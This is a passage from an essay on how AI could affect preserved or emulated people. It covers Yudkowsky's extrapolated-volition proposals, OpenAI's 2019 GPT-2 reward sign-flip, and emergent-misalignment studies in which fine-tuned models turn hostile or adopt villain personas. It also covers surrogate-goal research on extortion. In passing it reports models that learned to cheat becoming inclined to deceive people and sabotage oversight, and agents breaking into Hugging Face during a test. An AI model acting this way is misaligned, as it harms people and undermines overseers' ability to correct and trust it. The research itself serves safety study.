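This is a reasonable reply to the worry about retribution, but it has two weaknesses. First, Fred already wanted to lose his hatred, but someone who sees punishment as justice may still endorse it after long reflection, as Aquinas and Edwards seem to have done. Second, hatred doesn't cancel out when its targets have no say. Yudkowsky would start with the billions of people alive at the time and let their combined wishes decide whether to include anyone else, such as chimpanzees. If nearly everyone in a later society condemned the people of our century, those in storage might have no vote.

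The proposal offers some protection to minorities. The AI would require less agreement to prevent a particular kind of future than to bring one about, and a strong preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. A minority who cared deeply about emulations might therefore be able to stop others from mistreating them. But in the same essay, Yudkowsky withdrew these rules as fixed parts of the design because they might make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better.

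He described one very bad outcome as "a real possibility". If only 20% of people would care about fairness, even after reflection, the other 80% might agree to let anyone with computing power do whatever they liked with it, including creating innocent minds and mistreating them, since this would not harm the people voting.

Yudkowsky still refused to write a bill of rights into the initial design. He thought programmers who settled such questions in advance would be taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity would add a bill of rights at the next stage. Anyone already running as an emulation before then might not have those protections.

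Instead, he suggested that the programmers might appoint a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve the AI or shut it down, but could not change any details. This would be a hard job, because real moral progress can look horrifying in advance. He writes that interracial marriage would have disgusted even most American abolitionists in 1800. His examples of futures that might shock us include one in which "everyone will be uploaded whether they like it or not". A judge might struggle to tell whether that was a disaster or something people had good reason to choose.

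A revived person's own wish to stop would not always prevail either. In Yudkowsky's scheme, a person's current wish counts, but the AI can override it if it predicts that they would later be horrified by their decision. That might save someone who panicked on waking, but it might also trap someone whose future feelings the AI had predicted wrongly. Yudkowsky considered an AI that gave each individual their own wish, but rejected it as a starting point because, he argued, people could later move from a collective system to an individual one but could not move back.

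Working out what people would want might also harm someone. If the AI could predict people only by simulating them in great detail, the simulations might be conscious, which would be mind crime. Yudkowsky hoped that cruder predictions would be enough, because what billions of people broadly agree on is easier to estimate than what one person will do. He worried that banning conscious simulations could bias the answers, and had no solution.

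Nobody has built such a system. A more modest proposal is to record people deliberating about moral questions, train a language model on the recordings, and use it to simulate similar discussions of new questions. Preserved people could not take part unless they had recorded their views beforehand. Otherwise, their interests would be considered only if someone else in the discussion raised them.

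### When alignment lowers the risk

Aligned AI would probably revive far more preserved people than an indifferent AI would, so it could raise a person's overall chance of a bad revival even while making each revival much safer. Suppose that without alignment someone has a 1% chance of revival and half of those revivals are worse than death, while with alignment the chance of revival is 50% and only 2% of revivals are that bad. Alignment then doubles the chance of a terrible life from 0.5% to 1%, but raises the chance of a good one from 0.5% to 49%. Someone who cares only about avoiding the worst outcome would see this as a loss, but most people who choose preservation would probably see it as a large gain.

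The result also depends on what happens when alignment fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a worse-than-death outcome is 2% if nobody attempts alignment and 0.5% if alignment succeeds. If an attempt has a 60% chance of success, it lowers the overall risk only if a failed attempt carries less than a 4.25% chance of that outcome. If the chance of success is 90%, that threshold rises to 15.5%. Better alignment work can therefore be worthwhile even if a failed attempt is more dangerous than no attempt.

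Aligning AI protects preserved people only if the AI, or whoever directs it, recognises emulations as people who can suffer and gives real weight to their refusals. Following instructions or reproducing public opinion is not enough. The AI also has to be strong enough to restrain others who hold brains or scans, or be part of an agreement that restrains them. People need to be able to correct its values without handing control to whoever would most like to abuse it. If the AI only obeys its owner, all these protections have to come from the owner and the law.

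## Whether training can reverse a goal: the evidence from AI models

The case for trying to align AI is stronger if failed attempts usually produce a system that doesn't work. The near-miss argument depends on a worse kind of failure, in which the AI is as capable as its makers intended but pursues what they most wanted to avoid. OpenAI accidentally produced a small example when a programming error caused a language model to learn to write the kind of text its trainers had rated worst. Since 2025, researchers have also found that training a model to give bad answers on one subject can make it hostile on others.

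### The sign error of 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a cheerful style. People read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. About 5,000 of these choices were enough to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would pick. GPT-2 then wrote about two million continuations, the reward model scored them, and training made GPT-2 more likely to produce high-scoring text. When this worked, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time.

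The written instructions told people to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, and never to choose it even if its tone was cheerful. Because of this rule, when a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage was.

The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only after training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, would have let the people rating the text halt the run.

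Ziegler and colleagues found the bug remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Errors in training code usually produce gibberish, and a system that produces gibberish is harmless. GPT-2 stayed fluent because of how its score was put together.

### Why the text stayed fluent

The training scored GPT-2 on two things at once. For a passage x and a continuation y, the score was

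R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

The first term, r, is the reward model's estimate of how much people would like the continuation. In the second term, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training would write y after x, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model would. β sets how much the second term counts. If the original model gave a continuation a probability of one in a million and the trained model gives it one in a thousand, the ratio is 1,000. Its natural logarithm is about 6.9, so the training deducts 6.9β from the score. The average of this logarithm over everything the model writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, so Ziegler and colleagues call the deduction a KL penalty.

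The penalty is there because a model can find meaningless text that scores well. In a similar task, where the reward came from a classifier of Amazon reviews, GPT-2 trained without the penalty wrote strings such as "easily easily easily". The original GPT-2 had learned to imitate ordinary writing, so a model that stays close to it produces readable text.

According to the paper, the bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. If this description is literally correct, the model should not have produced fluent text. Reversing both terms gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which is −R. Training on that score would reward the model for moving as far as possible from ordinary writing, and it would end up producing gibberish.

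The error probably acted twice, as the pseudonymous video-maker Writer suggests in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*. It first reversed the sign of the penalty, giving r + β log(π/ρ), and then reversed the sign of the whole score, giving −r − β log(π/ρ). The penalty therefore ended with its original sign, while r was reversed. This explanation also fits the paper's remark that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text, if "the reward" there means the whole score R. It is still a reconstruction, since OpenAI has never published the exact details. A bug that reversed r alone would have led to the same final formula, but would not match the statement that the penalty flipped as well.

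As an invented example, suppose the reward model scores cheerful text 3, explicit text −3 and gibberish 0. The penalty is 1 for a model that has learned to write either cheerful or explicit text, and 10 for one that has learned to write gibberish.

| Kind of text | Intended score (r − penalty) | Both terms reversed (−r + penalty) | Penalty reversed twice (−r − penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and cheerful | 2 | −2 | −4 |
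| Fluent and explicit | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | −10 | 10 | −10 |

Cheerful text scores highest in the first column, gibberish in the second, and explicit text in the third, which is the only column that matches what happened.

The paper also gives a formula for the best possible model under the intended score, which writes y with probability proportional to ρ(y|x) × e^(r/β). After the double reversal, this becomes ρ(y|x) × e^(−r/β). With β at 0.5, a continuation that the reward model scored −2 would become about 3,000 times more likely relative to one it scored 2. The formula still includes ρ, so text that the original model would almost never have written remains unlikely. The model therefore still writes fluent English, but it favors continuations with low scores.

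GPT-2's fluency and its goal came from different parts of the score, and the error reversed only the goal. In many systems, such an error would also damage the system's skill. In a 2020 forum discussion of the bug, one participant imagined an AI programmer that had learned its skill by being rewarded for good code. Reversing that reward would teach it to write broken code, which would make it mostly harmless.

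The worst output was also the worst only by a narrow standard. The reward model scored the tone of a passage and the couple of dozen words after it, and it had learned to give explicit text low scores because people rejected it. Nothing in GPT-2's training came close to V, the full measure of human values.

### Estimates for a more powerful AI

Anirandis, the forum user who had started the discussion, asked whether the bug meant that the same error was a realistic danger in a far more powerful AI. One participant replied that people would turn the system off, as OpenAI had done, because it would not learn fast enough to stop them. The participant was apparently the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, since Anirandis later mentioned asking him a follow-up question that appears in the thread.

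Shah's estimate was for an AI that starts with no knowledge and is trained on the negative of the intended goal. He put the chance that it would kill everyone before anybody noticed a problem at under one in a million. He thought it would most likely fail to learn anything, as had happened many times when he made this mistake himself. He would have given a lower figure but was wary of very small probabilities.

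Another participant lowered their estimate from about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, to about 1 in 30,000 after hearing this argument. That is still more than 30 times Shah's upper limit. They still worried that an important AI might learn faster than expected, that the people in charge might be grossly negligent, or that training might skip the stage when an AI has the wrong goal but is too weak to hide it. They also gave weight to the error having already happened once at a major company.

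Shah's estimate was for an AI that kills everyone, and the other participant's was for outcomes worse than that, so one might have expected the second figure to be lower. Both were guessing, with no record of similar failures to count.

Their main disagreement was about how an AI gets its abilities. If it learns them while being trained towards a reversed goal, it will be incompetent and obviously wrong at first, and people will have time to step in because the AI will not yet have learned the skills to deceive them. Shah accepted that a sign error could do great damage if someone built a highly capable AI with no goal and then inserted one as code for it to follow literally, but he seriously doubted that anyone would build AI that way. If they did, he thought the bigger problem would be that nobody knew how to write down the right goal.

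Today's systems don't fit either description, because they learn most of what they know from human writing before reward training begins. GPT-2 had already done so when the sign flipped. A reversed reward would act on a system that knows a great deal, so Shah's reassuring early period of incompetence could be much shorter than he described.

But the later training changes a model's behaviour in small steps rather than inserting a finished goal, and someone reading GPT-2's output that night would soon have seen which way it was changing. A much more capable model might be able to hide such a change, but at the start of the faulty training it would have no obvious reason to, because it would not yet have the reversed goal. By the time it did, its behaviour would probably have revealed the change, provided somebody was checking.

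An error after release could be harder to catch. Anirandis came to think that a sign error would rarely survive testing, and worried more about systems that keep learning while in use. In an example the essayist Gwern had given, a programmer changes the meaning of a yes-or-no database setting but forgets to update the programs that depend on it. A system that learns from those programs then starts to push its target in the wrong direction, after it has gained all its abilities and passed its tests.

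### Narrow training and broad hostility

Training can also turn a model against its developers' intentions without a reversed sign. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Some advocated enslaving humans, according to *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026). Betley's group named the effect emergent misalignment.

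Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then tested how general the effect was in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical, but not if it only expressed a wish for more power. Training on bad advice in any one of these fields made the model broadly misaligned, while training on good advice did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

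Training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice. The effect was just as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so the bad advice was not merely undoing refusal training.

Wang and colleagues' experiment on o3-mini is the closest of these to the 2019 bug. The model, made by OpenAI, writes out its reasoning before it answers. They trained it with an automatic grader that gave higher rewards to inaccurate answers, rather than showing it examples of bad answers. As training went on, the model became less accurate and more misaligned in general. In its written reasoning, it sometimes adopted a persona such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy". A reward is a single number, so it gives a model much less information than thousands of written examples do. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that general misalignment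 is easy to bring about because the model already contains something that matches it.

This result makes a reversed reward look somewhat more worrying than the GPT-2 case alone would. GPT-2 learned the opposite of what its raters wanted on the one thing they were rating, whereas o3-mini was rewarded for inaccuracy and also developed malice, which nobody had rewarded.

Vetter and colleagues repeated the basic experiment on four smaller, downloadable models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and fine-tuned a second copy on sound advice from the same field as a control. Each fine-tuned model answered each of eight open-ended questions 30 times, and another AI model judged the 240 answers. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers between 17% and 35% of the time. No control gave more than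 one misaligned answer in 240 (0.42%).

### Characters learned from human writing

Both groups used a sparse autoencoder to find out why the effects of narrow training spread. This second network breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, called features. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as sarcasm or a refusal. The researchers looked for features that became more active after the bad training. They then used a technique called steering, adding these features to a normal model's activity or subtracting them from a misaligned model's, to see what changed.

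Wang and colleagues started with 2.1 million features in GPT-4o and narrowed them down to the ten with the most control over misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made an ordinary GPT-4o answer like a cartoonish villain, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm.

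One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from human writing, including villains. If developers later train it to give harmful medical advice, becoming more like a villain is an easy way to fit the examples, because a villain would give such advice. The model then picks up the villain's other habits as well.

Adding one feature to Gemma 3, the largest model Vetter and colleagues tested, raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Its answers described it as a "harmful assistant" and proposed cruel plans in cynical language, although they sometimes added that the plans were hypothetical. Features picked at random from those that had shifted most had almost no effect in the three other models, so the change was not just a result of disturbing the model.

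Vetter and colleagues also looked for the source of these characters. They ran a million web pages through the models, and the pages that most activated the harmful features often contained fictional villains, domination or mockery. Many came from blogs and fan sites about fictional characters. The models' real training data is secret, so the researchers used the web pages as a substitute, and the match does not prove that such writing created the features.

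In a further test, the researchers turned the most relevant pages into answers to questions, keeping the human authors' content and tone, and fine-tuned models on them. No model gave misaligned answers more than 4.6% of the time, and the model with that rate was incoherent about a third of the time. When an AI model instead wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, the rate in Gemma 3 reached 10.4%, against 4.0% for questions and answers based on random pages at the same training setting. Training a model on pages about villains is apparently not enough to make it act like one. Vetter and colleagues suggest that bad fine-tuning may attach a character the model has already learned to its role as an assistant.

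If they are right, this weakens the argument that an AI whose training went wrong would be indifferent to people. In these experiments, models whose training went wrong drifted towards a very human idea of a bad character, and such characters take a great interest in other people. But they only loosely resemble −V. According to Vetter and colleagues, most of the harmful features have the pursuit of power and control in common. A villain who wants to rule the world might treat a stored brain as worthless, and would not necessarily want anyone in it to suffer.

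### Whether hostile answers come from a lasting goal

A goal that could endanger preserved people would have to persist for a long time and guide the AI's actions even when no prompt raised the subject. These experiments tested something much more limited. Researchers chose questions that might draw out misaligned answers, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world, and a model can write a villain's speech in reply without having any goals.

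An average rate also hides how hostile answers are spread across questions. A model that is hostile in 35% of its answers might be hostile about a third of the time on all eight questions, or nearly every time on three of them and never on the other five. The second pattern would look more like a habit triggered by certain subjects than a general goal. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. It also reports signs that a model's internal activity on a question before the bad training could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards, which again suggests that the training brings out tendencies already present.

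Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that critics have called the standard test unrealistic and too dependent on its small set of questions and its scoring thresholds. They reply that in another study with the same kind of AI judge, two human readers agreed with the judge 91% and 93% of the time on whether an answer was misaligned. That agreement supports the counts of hostile answers, but it doesn't settle whether the answers reflect a goal.

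The effect was also easy to undo. Wang and colleagues retrained the GPT-4o model that had learned from 6,000 pieces of insecure code, this time on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code. Vetter and colleagues got a similar result by steering a Llama model that had been trained on harmful medical advice. Strengthening a feature connected with the assistant's ordinary role cut misaligned answers from 23% to under 2%.

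An AI attached to its goal might try to keep it, for example by behaving well during the correction and reverting later. Nothing in these results suggests that this happened, though the models may not have been capable of it and the tests were not designed to detect it. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misaligned behaviour had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps, and the model that trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one that trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues warn that their results apply to this type of misalignment and do not mean that light retraining would fix others.

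Models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks behaved differently. They scored zero on the main test of misalignment and produced none of the villainous talk, but they were more inclined to deceive people and sabotage oversight. That kind of failure would be harder to spot, and it looks more like a system trying to get a good score than one that wishes people harm. Similarly, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

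None of these experiments involved an emulated person, or gave a model lasting control over anything that could suffer. A more informative experiment would give a misaligned model a long task with simulated characters in its care, where mistreating them didn't help with the task. If the model neglected them, that would fit the view that a failed AI would be indifferent. If it actively harmed them across many different tasks, that would be stronger evidence that faulty training can produce a cruel goal as well as cruel language.

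## Whether an AI can be designed to stay far from the worst outcomes

Developers can test for errors like OpenAI's reversed sign, or choose a design in which no small error would lead to a life worse than death. Yudkowsky defends the second approach in an Arbital article, where he calls it separation from hyperexistential risk. He asks how many things would have to go wrong to turn the intended AI into one that does something worse than killing everyone quickly. If a single reversed sign would be enough, the design is too close to the danger, even if that error is unlikely.

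Yudkowsky doesn't ask designers to keep an AI as far from causing extinction as from causing outcomes worse than death, because he thinks that is unattainable. An AI powerful enough to save the world could also destroy it if its internal limits failed. He compares this to a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34, which is very similar to one that gets −34. Engineers just try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other. Outcomes worse than death are a much narrower category than extinction, so designers can try to avoid anything close to them as well.

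Suppose one project in 1,000 lets a serious error through, and one such error in ten leads to a worse-than-death outcome, for an overall chance of one in 10,000. If a different design meant that only one error in 10,000 led to such an outcome, the chance would fall to one in 10 million, even with just as many errors. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that avoiding the worst cases may be easier than solving alignment, since it may require only rough control over an AI's preferences.

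### A decoy in the goal

Yudkowsky first considers giving the AI a decoy. Its utility function would be U = V + W, where V captures human values and W ranks something meaningless as the worst possible outcome, such as a piece of paper with a particular long number written on it.

In the earlier example, V gave 100 to flourishing, 0 to extinction and −1,000 to endless misery. Suppose W gives −1,000,000 to a universe full of this paper. Working normally, the AI chooses flourishing and makes no paper. If the signs of these scores flip, misery scores 1,000 and paper 1,000,000, so the AI makes paper. This would be as bad as a paperclip maximiser, but no worse. Anyone trying to extort something from the AI would also threaten to make the paper.

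The penalty would have to grow with the amount of paper, because if only the first piece counted, an AI with reversed goals could print one piece and use the rest of its resources to cause misery.

Yudkowsky thinks this patch would fail because the AI would remove it. The only reason anyone would have to write that number on paper is that the AI's goal counts it as terrible, so the AI could best prevent this by leaving W out of any successor it builds. It would keep V, because people are more likely to flourish if a powerful AI is working toward that. The successor would then have no decoy, and reversing the sign of its goal would again produce −V.

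A second patch makes W refer to something that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway, such as the formation of a rare crystal. The AI then has a reason to keep W, because a successor without it would let the crystals form. Arbital adds that W must carry so little weight that the AI spends only a small effort on preventing the crystals.

A small weight could still make a strong decoy. If each crystal subtracts one point and only a few form naturally, the AI gains little by preventing them, while a reversed AI could make trillions. But a reversed AI would choose whatever scored the most points per unit of resources, so crystals would have to score higher than misery. Nobody could check whether they did without knowing V in detail. The AI might also prevent all the natural crystals early on, and then it would again have a reason to delete W.

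Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked whether any utility function gives good results when maximised and no bad ones when minimised. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* quotes an answer from Stuart Armstrong, which gives one excellent future a score of 1, another a score of −1, and everything else 0. An AI that minimised this function instead of maximising it would aim for the second excellent future. Armstrong's answer depends on assumptions about which mixtures of outcomes the AI can bring about, and somebody would have to describe both excellent futures correctly. If the AI could reach neither, it would have no reason to prefer an ordinary life to a terrible one, because both would score 0.

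### An AI without a full account of human values

Yudkowsky would prefer to start with a limited AI that carries out particular tasks and avoids any side effects its operators have not approved. Because it would avoid harmless side effects as well as harmful ones, it would not need a list of the things people fear most. Its goal would never include a complete account of human values, especially the part that ranks some outcomes as worse than death, so reversing the goal would not make the AI pursue anything worse than paperclips.

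Such an AI might still learn from examples that people had labelled. Yudkowsky suggests giving death and everything worse than death the same label. If acceptable results score 1 and the rest score 0, a reversed AI would aim for a 0. Killing everyone and keeping them alive in misery both score 0, but killing them is probably easier. He warns that subtle problems remain, since some errors might still lead the AI to the true V.

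An early AI should therefore not aim to learn human values in general, which rules out starting with Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

One reader objected on Arbital that if such an AI had to choose between extinction and something worse, it would not care which happened, so it would prefer a plan with a 0.9% chance of endless misery for everyone to one with a 1% chance of killing them. The reader added that it would also refuse to let a severely ill person die, however much they begged, because they would have some chance of enjoying life again.

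That would be a serious problem for a revived person, because the shared label removes the AI's reason to let them stop. Operators could reserve such decisions for themselves, and a limited AI should not be running people's lives anyway. But the design would be a poor basis for an AI that looked after emulations.

### Doing without models of people

Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took the idea further in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They urged researchers to put more effort into AI that models nothing about people, including their values, their approval and how they think.

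Part of their argument is that an AI's behaviour depends on what it knows, and a bug changes that dependence in ways nobody intended. If the AI knows little about people, its faulty behaviour cannot depend much on what they dread. A reversed sign in an AI that solves abstract puzzles is therefore less worrying than one in an AI that tries to please people. Detailed models of people also raise the risks of extortion and mind crime.

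Modelling people also makes an AI's work harder to check. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a transport system for a new city. If it has learned about transport but not about people, a design that looks good to human inspectors is probably good. If it has also learned what impresses inspectors, the design may only look good. They compare this to a student who studies old exam papers instead of the subject. An AI looking after emulations could similarly learn what makes an emulation appear content to visitors.

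They acknowledge that keeping an AI from modelling people has major drawbacks. An AI that only proved theorems or built things atom by atom might be safer, but it isn't clear how anyone would use it to produce a good future. People usually describe what they want vaguely, so an AI needs to understand them to fill in the rest. Even technical tasks can involve people, since a transport system is built for them and a puzzle contains information about whoever set it. An AI that modelled people might also be better at many jobs, so developers who avoided this could fall behind.

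Revival is an even harder case because repairing or emulating a human brain requires a very detailed model of one. An AI that knew nothing about people might help humanity through a dangerous period, but some other system would have to revive anyone in storage.

### What language models already know

Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI that learned in a computer-generated world to be less likely to model people than one that learned from human text and video. Developers of the leading systems chose to train them on human text.

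Language models already contain a good deal of information about what people want to avoid. For *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues used GPT-4 to write scenarios in which somebody threatens the user. The researchers filtered and corrected the results by hand, but the model could already generate plausible ways to hurt a person's business or reputation.

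If developers cannot withhold this knowledge, they can still try to keep it out of the AI's goal. They could apply Yudkowsky's shared label to the ratings that train a reward model. If OpenAI's raters had given every unacceptable text the same low score, the reversed model would probably still have written something unacceptable, but the reward would not have favoured the most extreme examples. Developers can also limit what a model is allowed to do, as Yudkowsky's limited AI requires.

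But the experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that shaping the reward is not enough, because training on a narrow task brought out a villainous character that nobody had rewarded. How close a language model is to a cruel one may therefore depend on which characters it has learned and how easily training brings them out.

Researchers could measure that to some extent by training copies of a model with deliberate mistakes, such as a reversed reward or a batch of bad advice, and recording how often the copies become cruel. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes work on getting a model to pick up some personality traits from its training without others, and the group's decision to concentrate on malevolent characters. Such tests are weaker than the separation Yudkowsky wanted, because they can cover only the mistakes that somebody thinks of trying.

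### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals address a separate danger, extortion, by giving a threatener a harmless target. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. Yudkowsky came up with his similar decoy independently.

In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about survival, so Bob can demand money by threatening to kill her. She decides to care just as strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If Alice refuses to pay, he makes the sphere and she stays alive. A sphere that size would weigh nearly 900 kilograms, so nobody is likely to make one by accident.

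The same trick could protect emulations. In the earlier extortion example, the uncaring AI demanded 10 units of resources, harming the emulations would use up 1 unit of its own, and the caring AI would consider the harm as bad as losing 100 units. Suppose the caring AI gives in 60% of the time, and the uncaring AI always carries out its threat when the caring AI refuses. The caring AI then adopts the surrogate goal and dislikes the sphere as much as the harm, so it still gives in 60% of the time. Making the sphere would use up 0.9 units of the uncaring AI's resources.

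| | Threat to harm the emulations | Threat to make the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Real loss if the caring AI pays | 10 | 10 |
| Real loss if it refuses | 100 | 0 |
| Average real loss | 46 | 6 |
| Uncaring AI's average gain | 5.6 | 5.64 |

The uncaring AI does slightly better by threatening to make the sphere than by threatening the emulations, so it has no reason to threaten them. The caring AI still loses resources to extortion, because a surrogate goal only removes the harm that follows when a threat fails.

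### What a surrogate goal needs

If the uncaring AI thinks the surrogate goal about the sphere is a bluff, it will threaten the emulations as before. But an agent that has already adopted a surrogate goal has a reason to keep it secret, since it doesn't want to receive threats about spheres either. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it, and hopes that advanced AIs will be able to verify each other's goals by running accurate simulations.

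Watching an agent's behaviour would not help much. Baumann points out in a later post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, that people usually judge what an agent cares about by what it spends effort on. An AI that visibly protects emulations and never does anything about platinum spheres seems to care only about emulations. It could spend resources on preventing spheres to prove otherwise, but that would waste some of what the surrogate goal is supposed to save. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study a partial answer, promises that others can check afterwards by seeing what the players did.

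The goal also has to survive any changes the AI makes to itself. Yudkowsky's objection to W applies here too, because the AI could avoid threats about spheres by ceasing to care about them. Baumann replies that the AI could also value keeping its modified goals. He admits that nobody knows quite how to build this in, and that making the goals unchangeable could prevent useful changes later. Alternatively, an agent could settle on the best overall policy in advance and stick to it. If that policy includes taking threats about spheres seriously, the agent doesn't have to modify its values.

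A surrogate goal could also encourage new threats. Suppose another AI would have to spend 20 units to harm the emulations, perhaps because other AIs would punish it. If the caring AI gives in 60% of the time, threatening the emulations would lose this AI 2 units on average, so it wouldn't do it. But if it could make the sphere for 0.5 units, threatening to do that instead would gain it 5.8 units on average, so the surrogate goal would lead it to extort the caring AI when it otherwise wouldn't.

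Making the sphere harder to produce creates the opposite problem. If platinum were scarce and the original threatener had to use 3 units to make the sphere, its average gain would fall to 4.8, so it would go back to threatening the emulations. The caring AI may not know how many units each threat would take to carry out. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models what happens when the threatener knows more about this than its target does. To be safe, an AI can make the surrogate goal easier to threaten, but this weakens its bargaining position.

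The caring AI must also not bargain harder. If its makers know that a refusal now leads only to a platinum sphere, they might tell it to refuse every demand. A threatener who expected this would have no reason to accept the sphere as a target. Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that surrogate goals may therefore work only if an AI adopts them before committing to any other way of bargaining.

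Developers could accidentally prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal by forbidding it to change its values without human approval. After a war that killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve the change. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to consult people. He expects this to add very little risk, though a misaligned AI could exploit any exception.

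Another difficulty arises if several AIs care about the same emulations. If each one chooses a different meaningless object, a threatener can pressure all of them at once only by threatening the emulations. If they all choose the same object, an AI that cares only a little about emulations may have to respond to threats meant for the others. Baumann concludes that agents would need to coordinate their surrogate goals so that similar values had similar substitutes, which he calls a difficult problem.

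### Tests on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals in language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a substitute that would cost the threatener the same. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him or to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with a working surrogate goal should be equally likely to give in to either threat.

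The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals in the model's instructions. A second was to fine-tune the model to respond to threats to burn money in the same way as ordinary threats. A third had the model work in separate steps, first deciding whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewriting it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally answering the rewritten version without seeing the original. This kept the model from reasoning that burning money would do the user no harm.

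Fine-tuning matched the two responses best, the three-step method came a close second, and instructions alone did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In another 1,216 scenarios, where money was at risk of burning but nobody had made a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1% to 5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

These were old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite many of the threats, so the three-step method gave results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Before the researchers added more detailed instructions, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the experiments don't show that the models had a stable sense of what they were protecting.

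The experiments tested whether a model can act as though it has a surrogate goal. No opponent decided whether to believe the model or which threat to make, so the experiments did not test whether the goal would be credible or would create new incentives to make threats. They also did not test whether the goal would survive self-modification.

DiGiovanni reported in April 2026 that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even when given plenty of background material. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since published initial tests of whether models make commitments that would rule out such agreements, but says a lack of staff is holding the work back.

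The theory has advanced faster. Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained without it. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of chicken, in which each player loses 9 if neither gives way. The players agree to play the same game with harmless tokens instead, so that each loses only 2 if neither gives way, and no other outcome is worse for either player. In randomly generated games, such agreements were possible much more often when players could also pay each other. These results assume that players can make binding commitments and will play the token game as they would have played the original, and it is uncertain whether powerful AIs would do either.

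### Protections built into an emulation

Other safeguards would go into the emulation itself or the system that runs it. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg, a researcher known for his work on the feasibility of emulation, proposes a principle of assuming the most. People should treat an emulation as having every mental property of the original brain until there is good evidence otherwise. Under this principle, researchers who emulate an animal should consider giving it simulated painkillers, which need not have the side effects of real ones.

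Sandberg also considers what to do if an early human emulation is damaged or in distress. Operators can stop it and store its state, which ends the experience without permanently ending the person. This leaves the question of whether the person has a right to be run again, since storing them forever would be no different from deleting them. He argues that researchers need reliable ways to detect distress and agreed rules about when to stop well before anyone emulates a human.

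A person might also want a command that ends their own emulation. Whoever controlled the hardware could disable the command, though, or start a backup made before the person used it. The command would therefore be only as reliable as whoever ran the hardware, unless something outside their control enforced it.

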